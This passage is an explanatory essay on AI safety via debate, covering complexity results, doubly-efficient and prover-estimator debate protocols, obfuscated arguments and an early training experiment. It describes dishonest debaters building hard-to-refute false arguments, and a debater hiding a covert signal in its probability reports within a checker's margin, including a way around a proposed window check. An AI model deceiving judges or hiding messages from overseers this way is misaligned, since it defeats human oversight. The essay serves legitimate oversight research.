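| Debate | PSPACE | Counting the primes in an exponentially large range |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Checking an exponentially long computation whose state is too large to read |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. A debate with a fixed number of turns covers only part of this class, but a debate whose length can grow polynomially with the length of the question covers all of it. Ordinary debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by searching every possible debate, one at a time, using no more memory than a single transcript needs.

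Cross-examination helps when even one moment of a computation is too large to describe. The halving method requires Alice to describe the computation's state at the halfway point. If she can only describe it vaguely, some exact versions will fit the first half of the computation and others the second, and Bob cannot tell which half to challenge. With cross-examination, he can ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate about single details. If she has a definite version in mind, the copies will answer consistently, and Bob can find the false step as if she had written everything down. If she has no definite version, he can show the judge two conflicting answers. This extends debate to NEXP, which includes claims whose full proof would be exponentially long.

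These results were not meant to predict that real models would solve every problem in such classes. *AI safety via debate* describes its PSPACE result as an analogy. The result shows that the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle, if the debaters are good enough. With realistic computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources.

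*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one that does not follow from its inputs. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob means, and three more for Alice's result and its two inputs. A computation a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits. Deciding who won a debate is also a computation, so Alice can write that out and let Bob look for an error.

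This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, and it gives little indication of how long a human would need. In the proof, each step is a simple logical operation that anyone could check against a table, but one step of a legal argument might take an expert all day to check.

### Human judgment at a disputed step

Doubly-efficient debate removes the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. In the protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, the honest side needs only polynomial time, and the verifier does much less work than either debater. These protocols can also handle questions that have no formal answer, because the computation can include human judgments.

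Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She asks a model to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws, keep the randomized trials that lasted at least six weeks and measured exam results, and combine their findings. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgment. The debaters use their training to predict what people would say, while the verifier can ask real people. Only the verifier's questions take up human time, so the debaters can work through a very long analysis without using much of it.

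If people always gave the same answer to the same question, Alice could write out her whole analysis and Bob could point to one disputed step. The verifier would check only that step, so the number of human judgments would not grow with the length of the analysis.

But people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version in which Alice reports probabilities. Suppose she reports a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. She and Bob then each get a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part of the sum, so if they draw 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the analysis continues as if the study were flawed. Neither can steer the result as long as the other's number is random. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he can stop the debate there. The verifier asks people about the study,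 and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to her figure.

The number of human judgments the verifier needs depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If every probability in the analysis shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of judgments needed grows with K², not with the number of steps, so for an analysis with a million steps, this saves work only if K is well below 1,000. A review of many studies may have a low K if no single study matters much, but a chain of reasoning in which every step matters can have a K as high as the number of steps.

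Even a fixed number of judgments can be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol requires Alice's figure to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the verifier's estimate, and checking this takes about 20 million human answers. The theorem is about how the number of judgments grows, and tighter constants may be possible, but this version of the protocol is not practical.

The protocol also requires Alice to write out her reasoning in enough detail for careful readers to judge every step, even though people will check only one. If she recognizes bad studies from patterns across thousands of papers but cannot put those patterns into checkable steps, the protocol cannot verify what she knows. The protocol further assumes that the debaters predict human answers accurately. If most people would miss a subtle flaw, an honest Alice has to predict that they will miss it, so the debate can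 reach the conclusion people would endorse and still be wrong.

### Winning while passing on extra information

Even when this protocol gives the right verdict, a debater can use the transcript for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance, which nobody asked her to establish. Bob has no reason to object if every piece of evidence supports the right verdict.

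The proof uses a simpler kind of signal. Alice wants the transcript to carry information about the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. She works out each probability honestly, then raises it slightly if the answer is yes and lowers it slightly if it is no. Bob estimates each probability himself and stops the debate if hers is too far from his. His estimates contain some random error, so he has to allow a margin, and Alice can hide her changes inside it.

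Holland and colleagues show that if each change is small enough, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation supports her claim. But information about the hidden question still builds up, and their lower bound on it grows with the number of steps and the square of the change, until it reaches a fixed share of what there was to learn. So an incentive to win does not stop Alice from sending the signal, and any other reason to send it could be enough to make her do so.

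For K = 1, the largest change this result covers is about 0.04 percentage points. With a change that small, the proof guarantees a substantial leak only if the transcript runs to millions of steps. The proof measures what someone could in principle work out from the transcript, not whether a human judge would notice the pattern or change their mind because of it. Holland and colleagues did not test any language models. The bridge example seems more worrying in practice because a reader could pick up the suggestion from a few well-chosen facts, but the theorem does not measure that kind of influence.

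A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a constant bias in one direction adds up. With a suitable window of steps, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, and one whose bias is large enough for that window to detect wins less than 1% of the time. But the verifier must check every step in the window. To catch a bias of 0.04 percentage points when K is 1, the window must cover at least 256 steps, and the verifier needs more than 500 times as many human judgments as for a single disputed step.

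Alice could probably still get around this check by alternating the direction of her changes in a pattern the intended reader knows. The changes would cancel out in Bob's total, but the reader could recover the hidden answer.

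## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the prime debate, Bob always knew which of Alice's two counts was wrong, so a few rounds of halving led the judge to the error. But someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step fails. Two engineers who have compared a payroll program's total with the bank records may be sure the total is wrong and still have no idea which of the program's thousand functions is at fault. If the engineer who wrote the program insists that every function works, the other can only reply that at least one doesn't.

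Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false but neither knows where it goes wrong. It fails because of one or a few bad steps, but it is so long that a simple search is unlikely to find them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Irving and others had already warned that the best play in a debate might be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest person arguing in ordinary language can often create this situation, and they had no remedy for it.

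### One false claim among 1,024

A little formal logic is enough to build such an argument for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, then makes two claims:

- Claim 1: A is true.
- Claim 2: If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims is false. It is claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false, so Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

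Alice then defends each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that are also 50% likely:

- Claim 1.1: If B is true, then A is true.
- Claim 1.2: If claim 1.1 is true, then A is true.
- Claim 2.1: If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- Claim 2.2: If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

| Case | The only false claim of the four |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1.1 |
| A false, B false | 1.2 |
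| A true, C true | 2.1 |
| A true, C false | 2.2 |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. Alice could have supported A with just B and "if B, then A", but B could be false even when A is true, which would give Bob a second flaw to find. A conditional like "if B, then A" can't be false when A is true, so a true claim always gets true support, and the error stays on a single path down the tree.

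She can keep splitting these four claims in the same way. After d rounds, the argument has 2^d claims at the bottom, and only one is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. Bob has to choose a branch ten times with nothing to guide him, and after one wrong choice every claim below him is true. His chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024, the same as if the judge checked one claim at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess. To keep the chance of missing the error to 5%, the judge would have to check 973 of the 1,024 claims.

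Now suppose that Alice is honest, and her argument for a true conclusion also depends on 1,024 claims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can say what the honest Bob said, that there is a mistake somewhere but he doesn't know where. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is safe to trust and the other says probably contains an error. Almost every claim in the dishonest argument is true too, so a judge who checked 100 different claims at random would still find no error in it about 90% of the time.

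The judge could learn more by finding out whether Bob would have noticed a mistake if there had been one. If he would have, his failure to name one is good evidence for Alice. The obfuscated argument works only if the honest debater can't show the judge whether a mistake would have been noticed. This could be because neither debater could reliably find a flaw in either argument, or because the honest debater has reasons to think a flaw could be found but they are hard to explain.

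### A number with secret factors

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors with an ordinary computer.

Suppose Bob honestly argues that RSA-2048 has factors. He runs a standard test that reports this without finding them, and he proves that the test is reliable in two steps. He first shows that a certain lemma is true, then that the lemma implies the test never wrongly reports that a prime has factors. Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, apart from itself. She chooses X so that both debaters find the two claims about equally plausible.

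At least one of Alice's claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he always knew, he could follow the false claim through smaller and smaller ranges until he found a factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post that extends the theory of doubly-efficient debate, Alice divides the range into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and Bob may have to check every interval to find one. Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof, saying that it must contain an error she can't locate.

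Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. Bob may be able to convince the judge that proofs about primality tests are much easier to check than claims about where the factors lie. Alice's failure to find an error in his proof then counts in its favor, while his failure to find one in her argument means little. Judges could learn to reject arguments like hers. It is also unclear, as one reader of their post suggested, why the judge couldn't check all of Bob's proof. The example shows that a dishonest argument can be easy to produce and very hard to refute, but not that a judge would mistake it for an honest one.

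### The physics debates

Few ordinary questions break up into neat logical formulas, so Barnes and Christiano describe a looser method. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. In the logical version, "If B, then A" had this property, where A was the answer. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must be substantial enough to help support the answer even if it is false. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer, then defends the sub-claim the same way, with a further sub-claim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, which make it easy to argue for a false conclusion.

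Barnes and Christiano published argument trees of this kind for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim. As far as they could tell, they could construct an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying, and it would be indistinguishable from an honest one.

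The honest arguments were long too. One tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written. The largest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge. Another honest tree had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a point that a judge could decide. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the other claims, because the tree's author had not thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it.

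This evidence is informal, and Barnes and Christiano do not report how often judges accepted obfuscated arguments or how often experts failed to find the flaw. Earlier in the project, Barnes and colleagues had tested their rules mostly among themselves to improve them quickly. A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had doubted every part equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The researchers also found the tactic in debates without a fixed structure, but they had more difficulty judging how much it helped there because dishonest debaters had many other ways to cause confusion.

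*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) observes that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments and suggests that debaters may be likely to end up using it in some settings. The trees are good evidence that skilled people can construct such arguments when they try. They give little indication of how often trained models would do so, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low. The replies to readers mention that models might be better at this strategy than people.

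### Why expertise may not help to find the error

Two expert debaters may both fail to find a mistake in an argument, even one simple enough for a layperson to follow step by step. Barnes and Christiano explain this by the difference between how the expert knows the answer and how the argument proves it. A mechanic who has listened to thousands of engines may hear at once that a bearing is worn, but proving it to someone who knows nothing about engines would take a long argument about vibrations, loads and the shape of the parts. If step 400 of that argument contained a mistake, the mechanic's good ear would be of little use in finding it.

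An expert's concepts make short arguments possible, but a layperson who lacks those concepts needs a much longer argument. The expert may also trust the concepts because they have worked in many past cases, and that experience is hard to turn into a chain of reasons. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checks every step.

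The same could happen with a language model that has learned useful concepts from its training data. These concepts may let it answer a question quickly without helping it find the error in an argument that doesn't use them. Perhaps no argument that people can follow uses them. Or there may be one that does, and the model would find any flaw in it but can't convince the judge that it would. In both cases, debate fails to bring out some of the model's knowledge. The model may be unable to put some of this knowledge into words at all, and debate was designed mainly to check step-by-step reasoning.

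Even a judge who cares only about whether the conclusion is true has some reason to ask how the debaters think. If Alice's argument has the same structure as the debaters' own understanding of the subject, Bob can probably find any flaw in it, so his failure to find one is evidence that the argument is sound. His failure may mean nothing if she built the argument out of steps that neither of them would normally use. But the judge can't reject every argument that differs from a debater's original reasoning, because an honest debater's argument may differ too.

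*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap in terms of computation. Human judgment is a kind of computation, so under a standard assumption about computers, people could in principle check anything an AI works out with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still make checking infeasible. For example, a model may have learned a quick method for a problem, while the version that people can judge is as long as the model's whole training dataset.

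Debate was supposed to deal with this by expanding only the disputed part. Suppose a computation takes 1,000 steps that an AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out would take a million steps. In a debate, Alice writes the first 1,000 steps, Bob names one that is wrong, and Alice expands only that one, for a total of 2,000. This works if Bob can judge the first 1,000 steps. If his honest response to every one of them is "I don't know", Alice can include one wrong step among the 1,000, and Bob may have to expand them all to find it, which takes the full million steps.

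### How far trust can reach

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real debaters to have. Barnes and Christiano came to think they had been too optimistic in hoping that a model's clever internal concepts would let it find its way around arguments far too large to write down. If the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those with a polynomial-length proof that can be verified by a polynomial-time checker that may make random choices. MA includes NP, and many computer scientists suspect the two are equal.

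A judge can trust an argument without reading all of it if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching through it. A judge can also trust an argument if it is robust, meaning that a false conclusion would require many false steps, so random checks would probably find one. Debate can therefore still help with arguments too large for people to check unaided, but such arguments may have to be small compared with the computing power available in training.

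*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound for arguments that are neither small nor robust. Suppose that every claim in a tree depends on two others that must both be true, as in Alice's argument, and that the claims at the bottom are all different. Bob and the judge can see the whole tree and question Alice freely, but they can otherwise learn whether a bottom claim is true only by asking for a human judgment on it. To reach the right verdict at least 95% of the time, whichever claims are true, they need at least 922 such judgments at a depth of 10, and the number doubles with each further level. A better debate protocol can't reduce this number without another source of information, such as knowledge that lets Bob recognize the bad branch.

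Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. The decision to pass a law may be one example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how the New York official Robert Moses drafted bills with a few well-placed phrases that gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without realizing it. The claim that a bill contains no such phrase is fragile, because a single one makes it false. A skilled opponent might spot the phrase, but if not, checking a sample of the text is unlikely to reveal it.

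The problem matters for any attempt to show that a system trained by debate is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out the claims such a case would need to support, including that debate gives nearly the same results as examining the whole argument would. It identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this claim could fail. Debaters with the resources to expand the whole argument tree would expose the false step, but a debate that follows one path can miss it.

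### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

One of Barnes and Christiano's readers suggested that Bob could stop looking for the false step and argue instead that nobody could find one in an argument like Alice's, even if there were one. This would probably work against the argument about RSA-2048, since Bob can explain why factoring is hard.

In the physics debates, the honest debater may have no such explanation. The replies to readers give the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. This feeling may be reliable, but it comes from experience, and a judge without that experience can't check it. Obvious warning signs don't help much either, because some honest arguments are long, complicated and dependent on every step, just as obfuscated ones are. A judge who rejected all such arguments would avoid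 being deceived by them but would also reject true conclusions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* turns part of this suspicion into a rule that doesn't depend on intuition. When Alice divides a claim into sub-claims, Bob can win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Suppose Alice argues that most published studies support her. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, one bad study could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. If she says that two thirds do and her conclusion is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the studies. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these by checking a random study that she says supports her. An honest Alice therefore has a reason to use arguments that a few errors can't overturn.

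The rule limits the sensitivity of each division, so it rejects an argument that rests directly on 1,024 claims that must all be true. But it may allow Alice to reach the same 1,024 claims through ten rounds of splitting in two, because each split is only mildly sensitive. Bob would then have at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her in a single debate, and it would take about 3,000 debates to raise this to 95%. The rule also makes an honest Alice lose if every argument she can find for a true conclusion is too sensitive. This may be reasonable when each step depends on imprecise human judgments, but it means debate can't confirm some of the things she knows.

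### Writing everything out first

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand before the debate begins. Each would then read the other's text and quote any passage that is contradictory or unsupported. As in doubly-efficient debate, Bob can then go through every step, and the judge needs to check only the one he picks. Bob failed when he could follow only one path through the 1,024 claims, but a language model could read them all in very little time.

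According to the reply to this reader, the method works and is close to how researchers would probably run debate in practice. But the debaters must have enough computing power to write and read the whole argument, which again limits them to MA. A tree of depth 30 has about a billion claims at the bottom, and one of depth 40 has about a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that an AI that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. In an ordinary debate, it would only have to explain the function its opponent questioned.

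If the debaters can write out their arguments in full, it is also less clear why anyone needs the debate. Barnes and Christiano note that a developer could train a model to imitate human judgments and use it to check both complete arguments for errors. An opponent may still be better than this model at finding errors, but debate was originally attractive because it could settle questions whose full arguments nobody could write down.

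### Questions with a planted answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. In the debate about RSA-2048, he could secretly choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy answers incorrectly, the debate can continue on this new question, where Bob can prove he is right because he knows the factors. If it answers correctly, Bob has to go back and challenge a step in the original argument.

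For this to work, Bob must be able to make up questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice cannot tell apart from the real ones. That is possible for factoring but not for every hard problem. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of digits, and nobody knows how to reverse it. If the problem is to find a text that produces a given string, Bob can start with a text, compute its string and ask Alice about that. But if the string must meet a fixed requirement, such as beginning with many zeros, he has to search for a suitable text like anyone else.

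A reader also asked why Alice's copy couldn't say that it didn't know. That answer would count against her only if Bob's question were about as hard as the ones she claimed to have answered, and according to the reply, nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful form. Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors have since taken a different approach in prover-estimator debate, where Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one.

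## Prover-estimator debate: a protocol for arguments with hidden flaws

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and no longer has to say where it goes wrong. Alice then has to find a part where his estimate is off. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) argue that these rules can make honesty the better strategy even when neither debater can find the flaw.

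### The rules and the payoffs

Alice, the prover, opens by saying whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is. A random draw then comes out "true" with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches the draw. Each round after that has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts that together would settle it.
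2. Bob gives a probability for each part. It may depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
3. Bob's figures for the parts imply a probability for the whole claim. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same rule, and if she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
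4. Alice picks one part, which becomes the next claim, and Bob has to defend the probability he gave it.

When the claim is small enough, a human judges it. The verdict counts as 100% or 0%, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict and whether she correctly said he was too high or too low. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor from one stage to the next and reach one point at the human check. With two rounds of splitting and a factor of two, the opening is worth 1/8 of a point, the rounds 1/4 and 1/2, and the check 1.

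Some claims at the bottom depend on details that only Alice can supply, such as an intermediate result in a long calculation. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate states these details, as in cross-examination.

### The four claims again

In the obfuscated argument for a false claim F, exactly one of four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice says F is true. Bob knows F is false and assigns it a probability of 0%, so the draw comes out "false" and Alice earns nothing.

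Alice says 0% is too low and splits F into claims 1 and 2. Bob gives each claim a 50% chance, but gives claim 2 a 0% chance if claim 1 is true. These estimates still imply a 0% chance for F, so Alice gains nothing. If Bob had treated the claims as independent, his estimates would have implied a 25% chance for F, and Alice would have won a quarter of that round's stake.

She then picks claim 1 and splits it into 1.1 and 1.2. Bob thinks there is a 25% chance that 1.1 is the false one, a 25% chance that 1.2 is, and a 50% chance that both are true. This matches the 50% he gave claim 1. Alice picks 1.1, which Bob thinks is 75% likely to be true, and a human checks it.

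| Stage | Stake | Claim | Bob's earlier figure | Average result of the test | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/8 | F | none | Draw says "false" | 0 |
| First split | 1/4 | F | 0% | Parts imply 0% | 0 |
| Second split | 1/2 | 1 | 50% | Parts imply 50% | 0 |
| Human check | 1 | 1.1 | 75% | True 75% of the time | 0 |

If Alice says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times in four and loses 0.75 the other time. If she says it is too high, she loses 0.25 three times in four and gains 0.75 the other time. Either way, she averages zero. If she had admitted at the start that F is false, she would have matched the draw and earned 1/8 of a point. With 1,024 claims at the bottom, Bob would give the one she chose a probability of about 99.9%, and she would again have no bet that gains points on average.

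In the older recursive debates, Bob lost because he had to choose a branch and could only guess. Here Alice chooses, and she can gain only if she knows something that his probabilities don't reflect. Suppose she knows that A is false and B is true. Then 1.1 must be the false claim, so she picks it, says that 75% is too high, and wins 0.75 points, six times what she would get by being honest. If she knows only that A is false, she gains 0.25 points on average from the same bet. The protocol therefore needs Bob to know roughly as much as Alice. If he also knew that A is false, he would put 1.1 at 50% and that average gain would disappear.

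### Stable and unstable arguments

The rules also have to reward Alice when she is right and Bob lies. Suppose a historian's claim that a town flooded in 1890 rests on nine records, any five of which would be enough. A mathematician's claim rests on a nine-step proof, and every step must be correct. Both claims are true, and all the records and steps are correct.

Bob can give each step of the proof a 90% chance of being correct and add that two steps are never wrong together, which leaves the whole proof with only a 10% chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent. If the proof is in fact correct, he is off by 90 points on the conclusion, but Alice can catch him only on a single step, where he is off by 10. The same trick lowers the estimate for the historian's claim much less. That claim fails only if at least five records are wrong together, which can happen at most 18% of the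 time if each record is wrong 10% of the time.

Stability measures how much an error about the parts can grow into an error about the whole. In the latest version of the protocol, an argument has stability ρ if Bob's error about the conclusion is never more than ρ times his largest error about a part. ρ is 1.8 for the nine records and 9 for the proof.

The stakes have to rise by at least this factor, or Bob may do better by lying. Suppose there is one round of splitting and the stakes double, from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1. An honest Bob who puts the proof at 100% gives Alice 0.25 points at the opening. If he says 10% instead, she gets an average of 0.025 at the opening and 0.1 at the human check, so lying halves his losses. If the stakes rise ninefold each time, he loses only about 0.012 points by being honest and 0.101 by telling the same lie. Doubling is enough for the flood records, where he would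 lose about 0.31 points by putting 90% on each record and 82% on the conclusion, compared with 0.25 if he is honest.

But steeper stakes make the opening reward smaller, and this reward is roughly the whole difference between an honest Alice's score and a lying Alice's score. After three rounds of nine-way splitting, it is about 1/10 of a point for arguments as stable as the flood records and 1/6,561 for arguments like the proof. A claim split in two has ρ = 2 if both halves must be true, so for a tree with 1,024 such claims the reward is 1/2,048. This gives no stronger a signal than letting Bob pick branches at random, which is consistent with the lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

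The stricter version published in June 2025 required errors to shrink between the parts of an argument and its conclusion, so that someone who gave each part 90% would give the conclusion perhaps 95%. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom. The proof uses an old technique that takes a vote among many unreliable signals. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, all nine flood records might be copies of one lost chronicle. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, works out how a hidden shared source would make the vote unreliable.

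Alice must also be able to answer the questions her argument raises. If she claims that the flood records agree, she has to know what each one shows. A mechanic who can hear that a bearing is worn but can't answer questions about vibrations and loads would fail this requirement, even if the diagnosis is reliable. Irving explains that the protocol needs the requirement because mathematicians can re-encode a problem so that evidence of its answer appears in many places. This would give almost any claim redundant support, but the support would consist of answers Alice couldn't work out, so her argument would be stable only in a formal sense.

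### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could in principle check step by step. Each split must have few parts, however long the question is.

Completeness means that if Alice has a stable argument for the correct answer and can answer every question in it, she can play so that her average payoff is at least the opening reward, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. This works because the stakes rise as the debate continues. A Bob who lies about the conclusion must eventually either contradict himself by moving back toward the truth or face the human verdict, and by then the stake is large enough to outweigh what he saved earlier.

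Soundness means that however Alice plays, some Bob can limit her average reward to little more than the opening reward times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 60% of the time, she gets about 60% of the opening reward. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard her sub-claims are. The protocol can therefore follow a single path through the argument, whereas doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument.

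Bob's probabilities can differ from an all-knowing observer's, as long as Alice can't tell, on average over many questions, whether a set of answers came from his probabilities or from the truth. The proof that such a Bob exists starts with one who treats all possible answers as equally likely. Each time Alice has a way to tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove that difference. After a limited number of adjustments, she has no way left to tell them apart. This procedure can't be run in practice, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody can obtain with realistic resources, so training would have to find a suitable Bob some other way.

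Together, the two halves give a result about training. Suppose Alice chooses her strategy first, knowing that Bob will then respond to it as well as he can. In the example with two rounds of splitting, the full honest reward is 0.125 points. If training brings both debaters to within 0.00125 points of their best play, and Alice has suitable arguments for all but about one question in 800, then by the theorem she will answer more than 95% of the questions correctly. The bound on Bob's computing power grows with the inverse square of the error the developer will tolerate. At this tolerance, that term alone is 640,000, and another grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. The analysis may be loose, but it doesn't guarantee that Bob can manage with little computing power.

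Only completeness requires stability and Alice's ability to support her own claims. Without them, she may be unable to establish something true that both debaters know, but she still can't earn the full reward for false answers. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is required for usefulness, not for safety. A developer can also monitor Alice's average payoff. If it stays well below the honest level, either training has failed or she has no suitable arguments, and the developer has no reason to trust her answers.

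Protection against false conclusions depends on other conditions, mainly that Bob responds well to the current Alice and that the human judges correctly at the bottom of the debate. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, asked what would happen if people always rated negatively worded claims as improbable. Alice writes the claims, so she could word them to make the human's probabilities contradict one another. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the human or by being inconsistent. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut through a much larger process in which people would judge every branch. If their biases would corrupt that process, debate can't be relied on to fix it, although some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

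### How much the theorem changes

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, a promise to avoid obfuscation, a little misleading. Irving agreed with her assessment, and according to the post itself, the result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

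Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case for debate, was less ready to agree. He asked whether Barnes had always known that obfuscation should threaten only completeness. For people who hadn't, he said, the theorem should be a significant update. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked how to recognize the honest arguments among those, and she doesn't think the new protocol solves their examples.

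I think she is right about those examples, and the later change to the stability condition makes little difference. She had called the 2025 condition "pretty strong" because it ruled out any argument in which errors add up, including every proof that needs all its steps. The latest version allows such arguments, but for a large one the reward for honesty is so small that it would hardly affect training. Still, unlike a policy of ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol gives Alice a reason to look for stable ones, and it doesn't require anyone to decide case by case which arguments look suspicious.

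Barnes sees two ways in which obfuscation might still be manageable. First, it may be rare in practice, either because dishonest debaters find it hard to construct or because most things a model knows have a compact, stable argument. She suspects that the honest debaters in her own physics experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also gives a counterexample from Christiano, in which a model that has learned to translate a language without any paired texts may know what a sentence means but have no compact, stable argument for its translation. The second possibility, which prover-estimator debate doesn't attempt, is a protocol that recognizes when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding closely enough that they would notice a flaw.

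Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, the case in which she won 0.75 points. Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters can use the same abilities, as two copies of one model could. He thinks if Bob can also see Alice's thoughts or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him, but he expects this to fail if she is a different or stronger model.

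Both sides want experiments. Irving thinks studies since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation, and Barnes wants well-trained judges to be held to high accuracy rather than a small improvement over a baseline. Pfau suggests debating whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

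### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models as prover and estimator to debate questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset based on passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into sub-claims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose which one to continue with. At the end, a stronger commercial model, standing in for the human, checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

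Both roles started from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The estimator learned from the checker's verdicts through the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. The estimator received five updates for each prover update, following the theory that the estimator should adapt before the prover changes again.

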